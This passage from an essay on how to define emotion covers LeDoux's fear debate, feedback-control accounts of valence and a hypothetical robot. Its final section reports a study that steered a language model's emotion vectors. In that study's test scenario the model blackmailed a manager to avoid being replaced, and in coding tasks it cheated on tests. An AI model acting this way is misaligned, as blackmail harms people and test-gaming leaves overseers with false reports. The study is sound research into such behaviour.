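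LeDoux puts the circuits that control a mouse's body temperature in the same class as those that help it escape an owl. But an active survival circuit does far more than a thermostat. It prioritizes some responses, inhibits others, arouses the brain and body, directs attention to whatever is relevant and promotes learning. The arousal also makes the circuit more sensitive to the threat that set it off, and slow-acting hormones can prolong the process.

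LeDoux calls the result a "global organismic state". It lasts, changes many processes, coordinates body and behaviour, and puts one goal ahead of others, so it would meet most of the criteria in the previous sections. Yet LeDoux thinks such states probably occur without any feeling, and suggests that even invertebrates may have them.

The ability to respond to danger is older still, and even bacteria move away from harmful chemicals. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) denies that they do so out of fear and holds that fear, unlike danger, is not universal among living things.

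### The argument in steps

The 2012 paper avoided defining emotion. LeDoux's later papers are more definite, and their argument about fear runs roughly as follows:

1. Fear is a conscious feeling. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, define it as the feeling one has when in danger.
2. Defensive survival circuits can detect a threat and produce behaviour and bodily changes without this feeling.
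3. The feeling depends on further processing in the cortex, by the same general networks that make people conscious of ordinary things such as apples.
4. So activity in a defensive circuit is not fear, and the behaviour it controls doesn't show that a creature is afraid.

The third step relies on a higher-order theory of consciousness, which holds that a mental state becomes conscious only when the brain also represents that state. In LeDoux and Brown's version, people have to interpret a situation as one that may harm them personally in order to feel fear. The interpretation draws on what they see, what they remember and how aroused their body is. The same account can therefore also explain fears that are unlikely to each have an inherited circuit, such as the fear of losing a job or of leading a meaningless life.

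LeDoux concludes that researchers should keep the word "fear" for the feeling and say "threat conditioning" instead of "fear conditioning". When researchers identified a circuit that controls freezing in flies, they described it as functionally similar to fear circuits in mammals. LeDoux thinks such language encourages journalists to report that flies feel fear much as people do. Many people believe that fear is located in the amygdala, so they are more likely to take the term "fear circuit" literally than a gene name such as *hedgehog*.

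### When bodily responses and reported fear separate

The first step is a definition, so experiments can't refute it. The second is a factual claim, for which LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, give four kinds of evidence:

- How afraid people say they are correlates poorly with their behaviour and bodily responses.
- When researchers show people a threatening picture in a way that keeps them from consciously seeing it, the amygdala and the body respond, but people report no fear. LeDoux and Brown add that this holds even when researchers explicitly ask people to examine what they are experiencing.
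- People with "blindsight" have damage to the visual cortex and can't consciously see things in part of their visual field. Threats shown there still produce bodily responses, again without reported fear.
- Some patients with damage to the amygdala can still feel fear, panic and pain, although such damage disrupts bodily reactions to threats.

If all of this is right, the feeling and the usual bodily responses can each occur without the other, which would be good evidence for two systems. Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, instead defend a single "central fear generator" that produces behaviour, bodily changes and feelings together. They think the amygdala is a major part of this generator but not all of it.

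Fanselow and Pennington start with the three patient studies that LeDoux and Pine cite. One mostly involved people with damage on only one side of the brain. In the other two, according to Fanselow and Pennington, bodily and behavioural responses survived along with the feelings, so the responses and feelings didn't separate. They also point to S.M., a patient whose damage affects both sides of the brain but is confined to the amygdala. She never reported more than minimal fear when researchers showed her live snakes and spiders, took her round a haunted house and played her frightening films.

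Patients without a working amygdala can still panic when they inhale carbon dioxide. Fanselow and Pennington attribute this to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that they think handles the most immediate dangers. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because whenever a patient still feels fear after losing one part of the proposed fear circuit, Fanselow and Pennington can attribute the fear to another part that survived.

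They respond to the evidence from unseen pictures by suggesting that feelings may need a stronger signal than bodily responses do. Suppose the generator's activity has to reach 2 to make someone's palms sweat and 5 to make them feel afraid. An unseen picture that raises activity to 3 produces sweat without fear, while a snake that raises it to 8 produces both. A single system can therefore produce a bodily response with or without the feeling.

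With those thresholds, however, nobody should feel afraid without a bodily response, and Fanselow and Pennington know of no such case. LeDoux's account allows for one, since people might interpret their situation as dangerous without much activity in a defensive circuit. Such a case would be strong evidence against the single generator, but researchers would have to measure many bodily responses before concluding that there were none.

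The poor correlations don't settle whether the body's response to a threat and the feeling of fear come from separate systems. Fanselow and Pennington argue that the correlations are stronger than LeDoux suggests. For example, sweating, heart rate and reported fear change together as people learn that something is dangerous and later learn that it is safe. And as with the components of Scherer's theory, a single central state can produce weakly correlated responses if each response also has its own causes. The second step of LeDoux's argument looks sound, because even its critics accept that the body can respond to a threat before the person feels afraid. But a single system could still produce both the response and the feeling.

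### Where consciousness would put the line

If emotions are conscious feelings, a thermostat has none because it feels nothing. The fly that stays off its food after a shadow, the crayfish that avoids the light after a defeat and the mouse that remains aggressive are all in states that persist or carry over to new situations. But this doesn't show that the animals feel anything, so on this definition it doesn't show that they have emotions. The functional criteria might then separate simple controllers from animals with global organismic states, but none of them would mark where emotion begins.

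LeDoux says that some other animals are probably conscious, but that this is hard to establish. People can describe their conscious states but not their non-conscious ones, whereas other animals can respond only through behaviour that might accompany either. LeDoux suggests identifying the brain mechanisms that support feelings in people and then looking for them in other species. Other primates have less developed versions of the prefrontal areas that matter most to LeDoux's theory, and non-primate mammals mostly have only some of these areas. These animals' feelings, if they have any, may therefore be simpler than ours.

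Critics think this is too chauvinist, in Block's sense. *The Affective Core of the Self*, a 2017 commentary, objects that LeDoux and Brown make emotion depend on an abstract representation of the self, which probably restricts emotion to humans. It cites decades of work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who found similar emotional circuits in all mammals and believed that circuits below the cortex produce raw feelings. If Panksepp was right, the third step of LeDoux's argument fails, and an active defensive circuit in a mouse is good evidence that the mouse feels something. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports a broader objection, that higher-order theories implausibly deny consciousness to many animals and perhaps to all of them. It adds that researchers still dispute how consistently prefrontal activity accompanies consciousness.

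A higher-order theory also has to explain why a thermostat isn't conscious. An engineer could add a chip that records whether the thermostat's switch is closed, so that the device represented one of its own states. Hardly anyone would think this made it conscious. LeDoux can reply that human consciousness also involves memory, a sense of self and a model of the situation. But these are further functional requirements, and a defender of the theory has to say how much of each is necessary. A discussion of LeDoux's later book, *The Four Realms of Existence*, raises a similar doubt. If consciousness is only the re-representation of mental contents, it might be just another kind of cognition.

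### Setting feelings aside

Adolphs and Andler defend the study of emotion without feelings by comparing it with the study of vision. Scientists have learned a lot about how people and animals see without first explaining conscious visual experience. Adolphs and Andler also imagine alien scientists with no concept of consciousness studying life on Earth. To explain complex behaviour, the aliens would have to suppose that animals have internal states, and one class of those states would roughly correspond to what we call emotions.

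They acknowledge an objection to the comparison. Seeing something usually matters because it makes information available to report and use, whereas the feeling seems central to an emotion. They answer that people may usually include feelings in their idea of emotion, but this is no argument against studying the other aspects of emotion. This defends the research programme well, but it doesn't show that what remains without the feeling should be called "emotion".

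People with blindsight respond to things they can't consciously see, and scientists study this as an unconscious form of vision. By analogy, a defensive response to an unseen threat could be an unconscious form of fear, and Anderson and Adolphs cite some evidence that people have emotions they are unaware of. LeDoux uses the same patients to show that defensive responses can happen without fear. The two sides can agree about how these patients respond and still disagree about whether fear has to be conscious.

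Adolphs and Andler's point that feeling alone can't separate fear from hunger is harder for LeDoux to answer. LeDoux and Pine's account suggests the reply that signals of low energy lead to fear when a person recognizes that they might starve. This is a sensible way to separate hunger from fear of starvation, but it relies on what the person takes the situation to mean, not on the feeling alone.

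Fanselow and Pennington make a similar criticism. They argue that in LeDoux's diagrams, only the input from the defensive circuit distinguishes fear from other conscious thoughts, so his theory reduces to theirs. That goes too far, since a circuit can contribute to a feeling without generating it. But both criticisms show that even a definition based on feelings needs some functional requirement to identify which feelings are emotions.

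### How much of the dispute is about words

In 2019 *Nature Neuroscience* asked the neuroscientist Dean Mobbs to lead an exchange among specialists on how to define fear. Mobbs (2019), in *Viewpoints*, credits LeDoux with recently reigniting a long-running debate. The specialists disagreed widely. According to Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, a magazine version of the exchange, Adolphs stressed that defensive behaviour is universal. Fanselow placed fear and anxiety on a continuum that depends on how imminent the threat is. In another view, the brain is a machine for making categories that continually creates concepts suited to an animal's way of life.

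Some of this disagreement is about words. Suppose everyone agrees on which neurons made a mouse freeze, and nobody knows what the mouse felt. LeDoux would say that a defensive circuit was active, Anderson and Adolphs would say that the mouse was in an emotion state, and Fanselow would say that it was afraid. No further measurement of those neurons would settle which word to use. Once "emotion state" and "feeling" have separate meanings, LeDoux disagrees little with Anderson and Adolphs. All three accept that animals have internal states that organize their behaviour, and that these states can occur without feelings.

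The choice of word still has practical consequences. LeDoux and Pine point out that people seek treatment because they feel afraid, and that clinicians judge a treatment largely by whether patients say they feel better. A definition that leaves feelings out could lead researchers to look for drugs that treat something other than the feeling of fear. Fanselow and Pennington worry instead about relying on people's reports of their feelings. These can be unreliable (a soldier may understate fear, and someone who wants a prescription may exaggerate it), and young children can't give them at all.

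The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck* proposes getting around the argument by studying how animals infer danger. In one kind of experiment, an animal learns that two neutral stimuli go together. Researchers then pair one of them with something unpleasant, and the animal begins to treat the other as threatening too, although nothing bad has ever followed it. This requires more than a simple learned reaction, and researchers can test for it without knowing whether the animal is conscious. As a threshold for emotion, though, it would be another functional criterion that a program could meet by storing links between events.

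### What drugs could reveal

Whether one system produces both defensive behaviour and felt fear is a question of fact, and the two sides should expect different results from drugs. In an invented example, a patient rates their fear at 8 out of 10, then takes a drug that halves the activity of their defensive circuit. If the feeling comes entirely from that activity and is proportional to it, the rating should fall to 4. If 6 of the 8 points come from the patient's interpretation of the situation and only 2 from the circuit's effects on the brain and body, the rating should fall to 7. The difference between 4 and 7 would be easy to detect.

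LeDoux and Pine hold that defensive circuits contribute to fear indirectly, for instance through arousal. Fanselow and Pennington wrongly describe LeDoux's two systems as entirely independent, in which case the rating would stay at 8. LeDoux and Pine's view is more plausible than full independence but harder to refute, because it fits either a moderate fall in reported fear or no fall at all.

Drug developers have in effect assumed the one-system view. They often test a compound by giving it to rodents, which normally avoid bright, open places. If the animals venture out more, the compound becomes a candidate for treating anxiety in people. The crayfish that entered the light after a dose of chlordiazepoxide underwent much the same test.

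LeDoux and Pine's best example of a treatment that failed despite promising animal results is a group of drugs that block receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone, which helps control the body's response to stress. These drugs reduce defensive behaviour in animals and reach the right receptors in people, but have had minimal benefit for patients. A two-system theory predicts this result, but it would also occur if the hormone mattered less to defensive behaviour in humans than in rats. To distinguish between these explanations, a trial would have to show that the drug reduced patients' bodily arousal and avoidance but left them feeling just as afraid.

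Fanselow and Pennington reply that animal tests did predict the benefits of benzodiazepines such as chlordiazepoxide. LeDoux and Pine accept that these drugs make some people feel less anxious, but suggest that the drugs may do so by blunting all emotions or by impairing attention and memory. This suggestion is also testable, because a drug that reduced only fear would be difficult for them to explain. They doubt that fear has a single location in the brain that a drug could target.

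Both sides also cite the drug D-cycloserine as evidence. Doctors have combined it with exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear, because it helped rats learn that a threat had passed. LeDoux and Pine report that the first 21 studies found no overall benefit in people. Fanselow and Pennington answer that the rat research had already given reason to expect mixed results, because the drug sped up this learning but didn't stop the old fear from returning. If they are right, the rat research was quite a good guide to the outcome in people, and the disappointing trials are not evidence for a second system.

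Researchers could also test this without drugs. If interpretation produces most of the feeling, changing the interpretation should reduce the feeling. Fanselow and Pennington note that nobody can cure post-traumatic stress disorder just by telling a patient they are safe. LeDoux could reply that much of the interpretation is unconscious and built from memories, so a therapist's reassurance doesn't change it. But this reply is useful only if researchers can measure the interpretation without relying on how afraid the patient says they are.

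### What people reported about the eye puffs

The 2025 eye-puff study is unusual because it recorded what people said as well as how they behaved. When given salt water, the volunteers called the puffs "unpleasant", and one said "it made me jump!", but on ketamine they largely stopped complaining. Kauvar and colleagues also found that the volunteers whose lingering eye closure decreased most reported the largest change in how the puffs felt.

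The lingering closure and the unpleasantness therefore decreased together, while the initial blink remained. A one-system theory would predict this result, and it supports using the lingering closure as a sign of displeasure in people. But a comparison among four volunteers is weak evidence that the closure and the unpleasantness are closely linked. Ketamine also affects much of the brain, so it could have weakened two separate systems at once. The volunteers scored higher on a standard scale of dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself and one's surroundings, which may have changed how they experienced everything, not just the puffs.

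The reports are even less informative about fear. A puff of air can be unpleasant without seeming dangerous, and in LeDoux's theory, people feel fear only when they interpret their situation as dangerous. In a more useful experiment, researchers would combine a real threat with a drug that reduced people's defensive responses without making them feel detached, and then ask them how afraid they were.

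The mice couldn't say whether the puffs were unpleasant, so Kauvar and colleagues had to rely on the animals' behaviour. Ketamine reduced the lingering eye closure in both humans and mice, which makes it somewhat more likely that the mice also found the puffs unpleasant. But a defensive circuit that worked without any feeling could produce the same behaviour and respond to ketamine in the same way, so the experiment can't establish that the mice minded the puffs.

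## Whether one simple device can meet the criteria together

Simple machines have met most of the functional criteria so far, but no single machine has met them all. Requiring all the criteria at once would therefore exclude these machines, but a device can meet nearly all the criteria with very few parts.

### The parts

Imagine a small wheeled robot in a workshop. It charges its battery on a pad in a patch of blue floor, and beside the pad is a dark box where it can shelter. Its controller works as follows:

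- Threat, *T*, is a leaky integrator with a time constant of 60 seconds, like the one that modelled the flies. A shadow detector, a bumper and a microphone feed it, and each adds 1 when it fires.
- Energy need, *E*, is a leaky integrator with a time constant of ten minutes. Sensors for battery voltage and motor current feed it. Away from the pad they push *E* towards 2, and on the pad their input stops and *E* drains.
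- A selector keeps the current aim, charging or sheltering, until the other need is at least 0.5 larger. This prevents dithering.
- A learned warning, *w*, records how strongly blue floor predicts danger, from 0 to 1. Whenever a threat sensor fires on blue floor, *w* moves part of the way towards 1. The learning rate sets how far, and is 0.1 when *T* is zero. When the robot later rolls onto blue floor, a colour sensor sends a signal of strength *w*, which adds 1 to *T* if it is above the sensor's threshold.
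- A shared signal carries the value of *T* to every sensor and to the learning rule. It divides each sensor's threshold, normally 1, by 1 + *T*, and multiplies the learning rate by 1 + *T*.

A state variable is a quantity that a system must store because its present inputs don't determine it. The robot has four: *T*, *E*, *w* and the current aim, which takes one bit. The shared signal only copies *T*, so it needs no storage. An integral thermostat has one state variable, its running sum.

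None of this is unusual. French and Cañamero (2005), in *Introducing Neuromodulation to a Braitenberg Vehicle*, used a simple model of neuromodulation to make a mobile robot forage.

### One episode

The robot is charging, with *E* at 1.5 and *T* at zero, when three shadows pass ten seconds apart. Thirty seconds after the last shadow, somebody closes a door. The sound has a strength of 0.5, half the microphone's normal threshold.

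| Time | Event | *T* | *E* | Aim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | First shadow | 1.00 | 1.50 | Charge |
| 10 s | Second shadow | 1.85 | 1.48 | Charge |
| 20 s | Third shadow | 2.56 | 1.45 | Shelter |
| 50 s | Door closes | 2.55 | 1.48 | Shelter |
| 105 s | None | 1.02 | 1.52 | Charge |

One shadow isn't enough to interrupt the charging, but three are. The robot then stays in its box for 85 seconds after the last shadow, although its battery still needs charging. The shadows also changed its response to the sound of the door closing, which a calm robot would have ignored. When the door closed, *T* had only fallen to 1.55, so the microphone's threshold was 1/2.55, or about 0.39, and the sound counted as a threat. Without that sound, the robot would have gone back to the pad nearly half a minute earlier.

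They also changed what the robot learned. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, three shadows would have raised *w* to 0.27, but because the rate increased with *T*, *w* reached 0.45. That is slightly too weak to register when the robot returns to the pad, and it has no effect the next morning, when *T* is back to zero.

Suppose that the next afternoon, with *E* at 1.6, the robot hits a chair twice in quick succession on its way to charge. *T* rises to about 2, which isn't enough to change the robot's aim, but the thresholds drop to about 0.33. When the robot reaches the blue floor, the learned warning therefore registers, *T* jumps to about 3, and the robot turns back towards its box. Nobody connected chairs to blue floors, and the robot had learned about the blue floor only the day before. This meets the stricter version of generalization, because the state affected a newly learned response.

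The design has a flaw, because threat lowers the thresholds, which then let in more threat. With *T* at 3, a workshop fan humming at a strength of 0.3 would keep setting off the microphone, and the robot might never leave its box. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg used the opposite rule in *Vehicles*, a 1984 book of imaginary robots that gradually become more complicated. As Cosma Shalizi explains in the review *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, thresholds in some of these robots rise with the overall level of excitation. This stops excitation from spreading out of control and also produces focused attention.

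### Valence as an error and as progress

The episode covers most of the criteria but leaves valence unclear. If valence is about things going well or badly, the size of an error is a better measure of it than the error's sign, which is the simplest suggestion. Suppose a thermostat can both heat and cool, and its target is 20 °C. Its error is +2 at 18 °C and −2 at 22 °C. The sign determines whether it heats or cools, but both errors are bad. If size is the measure, the best state a thermostat can register is the absence of error.

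The robot does slightly better, because it withdraws from threats and approaches when it needs energy. That satisfies the simplest version of valence in the 2014 list. But approach doesn't always indicate a positive state, since hunger is unpleasant and still sends an animal towards food.

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier have a better account, which they developed as part of a theory of behaviour as feedback control. In their theory, one loop reduces the distance between a person and a goal. A second loop runs alongside it, measures how fast that distance is shrinking and compares the speed with a standard. The error in the second loop is affect, their word for the positive or negative quality of a feeling:

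affect = actual rate of progress − required rate of progress

Suppose a house should warm by 2 degrees an hour. If it is at 14 °C and warming by 3 degrees an hour, the result is +1, although the house is still very cold. If it is at 19 °C and warming by 1 degree an hour, the result is −1, although the house is close to its target temperature. People's feelings often follow the same pattern. A medical student who learns steadily can still feel bad if the course requires faster progress.

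The theory distinguishes progress towards something good from progress away from something bad. Doing well at pursuing something good brings eagerness or elation, and doing badly brings frustration, anger or sadness. Doing well at escaping a threat brings relief, and doing badly brings fear or anxiety. More recent theories apply the same structure to the brain's predictions. In *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper about why people enjoy difficult video games, positive valence arises when prediction error falls faster than expected.

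Researchers disagree about what the signal should do. For Carver and Scheier, negative affect prompts more effort and raises the goal's priority, while positive affect lets a person ease off and attend to something else. The robot architecture in *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* does nearly the reverse. Faster progress than expected makes the robot more likely to continue, and slower progress can make it choose another task. Carver and Scheier's account partly allows for this, because they hold that people give up when they doubt success enough. Still, if valence means a tendency to approach or withdraw, the same positive signal has opposite valence in the two designs.

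To add Carver and Scheier's loop, the workshop robot needs one more state variable, the last battery reading, to calculate its rate of charging. Suppose the battery should gain 2 percentage points a minute. If it gains 4, affect is +2, and the selector could treat the energy need as 0.5 smaller than it is. The robot would then have left the pad after the second shadow instead of the third, because charging was going well enough to interrupt.

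If Carver and Scheier are right, valence can't separate emotion from feedback control, because feedback control produces it. Engineers also often combine two loops to make a machine's response quick and stable. The theory doesn't imply that such machines feel anything. Carver and Scheier hold that people experience the second loop's error as a good or bad feeling, but the equation doesn't explain why anyone experiences it. A definition of emotion that leaves out feeling, however, keeps only the part of the theory that a machine can copy.

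### The verdicts side by side

The table below compares the robot, which has five state variables, with three ordinary controllers, a fruit fly and a person. The on-off thermostat is the simplest kind, with a single switching temperature.

| Criterion | On-off | Proportional | Integral | Robot | Fruit fly | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
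| Valence | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalization across contexts | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global modulation | No | No | No | Yes | Doubtful | Usually |
| Synchronization | No | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Often weak |
| Interrupts one goal for another | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious feeling | No | No | No | No | Unknown | Yes |

Valence is doubtful for the ordinary controllers because the sign of an error shows which way to act, not whether things are going well. The robot's global modulation covers only two kinds of process, sensing and learning. Anderson and Adolphs describe experiments in which repeated puffs of air made flies restless for some time afterwards, and dopamine controlled how long. This is good evidence of persistence, but it doesn't show that a threat changes how flies learn.

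Synchronization is doubtful for the robot because it lacks one component, expression, which a buzzer would supply. Its evaluation of danger, its sensitivity and its movements change together during a fright and work separately at other times. The evidence on flies mostly concerns several actions changing together, which count as a single component. The entries for humans are qualified because mild emotions may not change learning and people's faces and bodies often don't match what they say they feel.

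On the functional criteria, the robot does at least as well as the fly. The comparison is partly unfair to the fly, because researchers can read the robot's properties from its design but have to infer the fly's from experiments. Better experiments could turn the fly's doubtful entries into clear ones, but they wouldn't change the robot's.

### The same problem for consciousness

Theories of consciousness face a very similar difficulty. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, take one proposed ingredient of consciousness after another and describe a tiny network that has it:

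- If consciousness needs signals that travel back as well as forward, two neurons connected to each other are enough.
- If it needs neurons that fire in synchrony, three will do.
- If it needs competing neurons that settle into a stable state capable of learning and working memory, seven will do.
- If it needs a loop between perception and action, a thermostat qualifies, and a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron can model it.

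Hardly anyone thinks these networks are conscious, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that the theories leave something out. They think each ingredient may be necessary but not sufficient, and they propose the argument as a benchmark that any theory of consciousness should meet.

A theorist could respond by combining several ingredients, but adding them doesn't make the network much bigger. Attention, for example, can be one extra input from a second small group of neurons. The same applies to emotion. The workshop robot's threat variable alone contributes to persistence, scalability, generalization and modulation, so requiring all seven criteria together may not be much more demanding than requiring one.

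The argument about two neurons has a firmer basis than the one about the robot. People are confident that two neurons aren't conscious because they have some idea of what it would mean for them to be conscious. If a definition of emotion leaves out feeling, it is less clear what people mean when they say the robot has no emotion. They may mean only that it feels nothing, which is irrelevant under that definition.

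### Accepting a minimal emotion

A functionalist can accept the result and say that the robot has a very small emotion. This doesn't imply that the robot suffers, because an emotion state needn't involve feeling.

Some theorists of consciousness similarly attribute an almost vanishing amount of consciousness to every small network. Herzog and colleagues object that if someone connected two such networks, it is unclear whether there would be one consciousness, two, or a new one for every group of neurons that met the definition. This problem is serious for consciousness, because a person seems to have a single unified experience, but much less serious for emotion states. If an engineer linked two robots so that a shadow over one raised the threat level in both, counting one shared state or two connected ones would be a matter of convenience.

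Removing the robot's parts one at a time raises a problem for the functionalist. Without the learned warning, the robot still shelters from shadows. Without the shared signal as well, it still weighs danger against its battery. If the battery sensors are also removed, only a lingering quantity that turns on a motor remains, much like the light with a motion sensor. If each removal only reduces the emotion, the light has a trace of emotion too. If the emotion disappears at a particular step, the functionalist has to say which one and why. The first option is consistent, but calling the light's state a trace of emotion doesn't help predict anything about the light beyond what its wiring diagram already explains.

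### Whether the robot only imitates emotion

Most people would probably say that the robot only behaves as if it were afraid. Braitenberg's simplest vehicles show why. One has two light sensors at the front, each connected to the motor on its own side. A lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, which turns the vehicle right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg playfully called it a coward. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up, and looks aggressive. If the wires are uncrossed but the sensors slow the motors, the vehicle comes to rest facing the lamp, as though it were in love. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a course handout, notes that many of the vehicles are easy to build as simple robots.

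These two-sensor vehicles have no stored state, so once the lamp goes out, nothing in the coward has changed. Its fear is only a description that an observer finds natural, and Braitenberg stressed that the vehicles contain only what their builder put in. Shalizi describes Braitenberg's moral as a law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", meaning that it is easier to design a mechanism that does something than to work out how nature does it. An observer who doesn't know the wiring may therefore imagine a far more complicated mechanism than the behaviour needs.

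Anderson and Adolphs, who cite Braitenberg, compare programmed displays of emotion to acting. An actor can cry convincingly without being sad, though they add that the most convincing actors recreate the real state by drawing on their own memories. They argue that a robot's ability to mimic emotional behaviour likewise doesn't show that it has the central emotion state their definition requires.

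This distinction works well for some machines. Suppose a toy replayed recorded cowering movements for 85 seconds whenever a shadow passed. From a distance it might look like the workshop robot, but nothing inside it would correspond to a level of threat. The acid test would reveal this, because the toy has no variable like *T* to adjust. If a technician raises *T* in the workshop robot, it shelters, becomes more sensitive to sound and learns faster, all at once, whereas disconnecting the learning rule changes only learning. The robot therefore has a central state by Anderson and Adolphs's own test.

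They could answer that the robot's state is central but is not a central *emotion* state. If a central state counts as emotional when it has the properties on their list, the robot's state counts. If it counts only when the system really has emotions, the argument is circular, because it has to assume that the robot has no emotions in order to show it. They also say that "central" refers to the central nervous system. That would exclude the robot without circularity, but only because of what it is made of, and they allow for artificial versions.

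They also can't dismiss the robot's state as a combination of several ordinary mechanisms, because they accept that evolution may have assembled emotion states from existing modules, some of which also serve purposes unrelated to emotion. They suggest that brains combine the listed features "in a specific manner" to produce emotion states. This is their most promising way to exclude the robot, since it might combine its features differently. But they don't say what the right manner is, and reasonably leave that to experiments. Until it is known, the four primitives and the acid test don't support the claim that the robot only imitates emotion, though the claim may be correct.

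### Requiring more of everything

The remaining option is to keep the criteria but require larger quantities, perhaps a thousand state variables or twenty aims. The robot has five state variables, three threat sensors and two aims, while a fruit fly has well over 100,000 neurons.

Any such number is hard to justify. Somebody who chose a thousand because worms seem to have emotions and toy robots don't would be fitting the criterion to conclusions they had already reached. Size by itself is also a poor guide. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think the line is better able to produce consciousness than three neurons connected in the same way. Similarly, a thousand copies of the workshop robot's threat variable, all fed by the same sensors, would add nothing useful.

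Measuring how complicated the connections are doesn't solve this either. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of whether a group of neurons is tightly connected and has many possible states. Herzog and colleagues reply that nine neurons, arranged in three loosely linked clusters of three, can score highly on it.

In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, the philosopher David Chalmers discusses Lloyd's use of small artificial neural networks as models of conscious experience. He asks why anyone should stop there instead of going on to the thermostat, which also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. He then looks for a processing requirement that would exclude the thermostat, but finds such requirements "remarkably hard to pin down". Requiring the ability to report an experience is too strict, because cats and dogs probably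 have experiences they can't report. Requiring the ability to think about one's own experiences seems too strict for the same reason. That leaves the ability to make distinctions and use them to control behaviour, which very simple systems also have.

Chalmers also argues that complexity never matters for its own sake. Life has to be complex because adaptation and reproduction require it, so what matters is what the complexity makes possible. This suggests that a fair test of any proposed amount is whether something changes when a system reaches it. The selector's margin of 0.5 would pass if a smaller one made the robot dither. Defending a requirement of a thousand state variables would mean showing that they allow something that 900 don't.

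Chalmers draws a more radical conclusion about consciousness. He thinks that a more complex model would explain more abilities but still not explain why there is any experience, so a theory of consciousness needs something other than a more complex model. Researchers can't draw the same conclusion about emotion states, because they have defined them by what they do. If the robot does too little, they have to identify something else that an emotion state does.

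One candidate is the ability to arise without a stimulus. Anderson and Adolphs note that many human emotions, perhaps most, come from remembering or anticipating events rather than encountering them. A person lying in bed can fear tomorrow's operation, but the workshop robot's threat level rises only when a sensor fires. This is a difference in kind, so it doesn't depend on an arbitrary number. But Anderson and Adolphs treat this ability as an elaboration that is prominent in humans, not as something every emotion needs. Requiring it would put the fly's state in doubt along with the robot's. It might not exclude machines for long either, because Braitenberg's most advanced vehicles have circuits that predict what will happen next, and an engineer could connect such a prediction to *T* as easily as a microphone.

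## Language models tested against the criteria

The workshop robot meets most of the criteria with five state variables. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of adjustable numbers and can write movingly about grief, but it may lack an internal state that lingers and fades, as the charge on a capacitor does.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called activations, that encode information the model has computed about the text. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, then to write as a helpful assistant. Tracking emotions helps with prediction because a frustrated customer and a satisfied one will finish the same sentence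 differently.

### Finding 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its synonyms. They then ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This left one direction in the space of activations for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

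To check that the vectors responded to meaning, the researchers varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. The vectors' activity shifted as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. In another message, the user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, although the user sounded equally cheerful both times. The vectors' activity therefore varies by degree with the seriousness of the situation, which is good evidence of scalability.

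The vectors also have a positive and a negative direction. The main axis along which they differ correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma-2-27B, a model without assistant training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports 0.76 and 0.83 in two other models. So the pattern isn't unique to Claude, and learning to predict human writing seems to be enough to produce it. But a program that only understood stories about emotion would need the same pattern, so changing the vectors gives stronger evidence.

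### Adding and removing desperation

Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting it. Sofroniew and colleagues first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations at the words for an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win 77 per cent of them with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

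The researchers also steered the model in a scenario set at a fictional company, where the assistant learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too good at recognizing the test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the manager in 22 per cent of trials. In a separate set of programming tasks, no honest solution could pass all the tests, so the assistant had to admit this or cheat.

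| Vector | Behaviour | With the vector subtracted | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate | Blackmail | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | Blackmail | 66% | 0% |
| Desperate | Cheating on code | about 5% | about 70% |
| Calm | Cheating on code | about 65% | about 10% |

These large effects came from adding a vector only 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations in the blackmail trials and 10 per cent in the programming tasks. Adding the desperation vector could also make the assistant cheat without any sign of desperation in what it wrote, so the vectors affect more than the choice of emotional words.

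Anger changed the kind of response as well as its strength. Adding a little anger made blackmail more common. When a lot was added, the assistant told the whole company about the affair, which left it without leverage. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend only on whether an emotion is positive or negative.

Because a researcher holds the state in place during steering, the results show what the state does but not that the model would maintain it on its own.

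### A diary reread at every step

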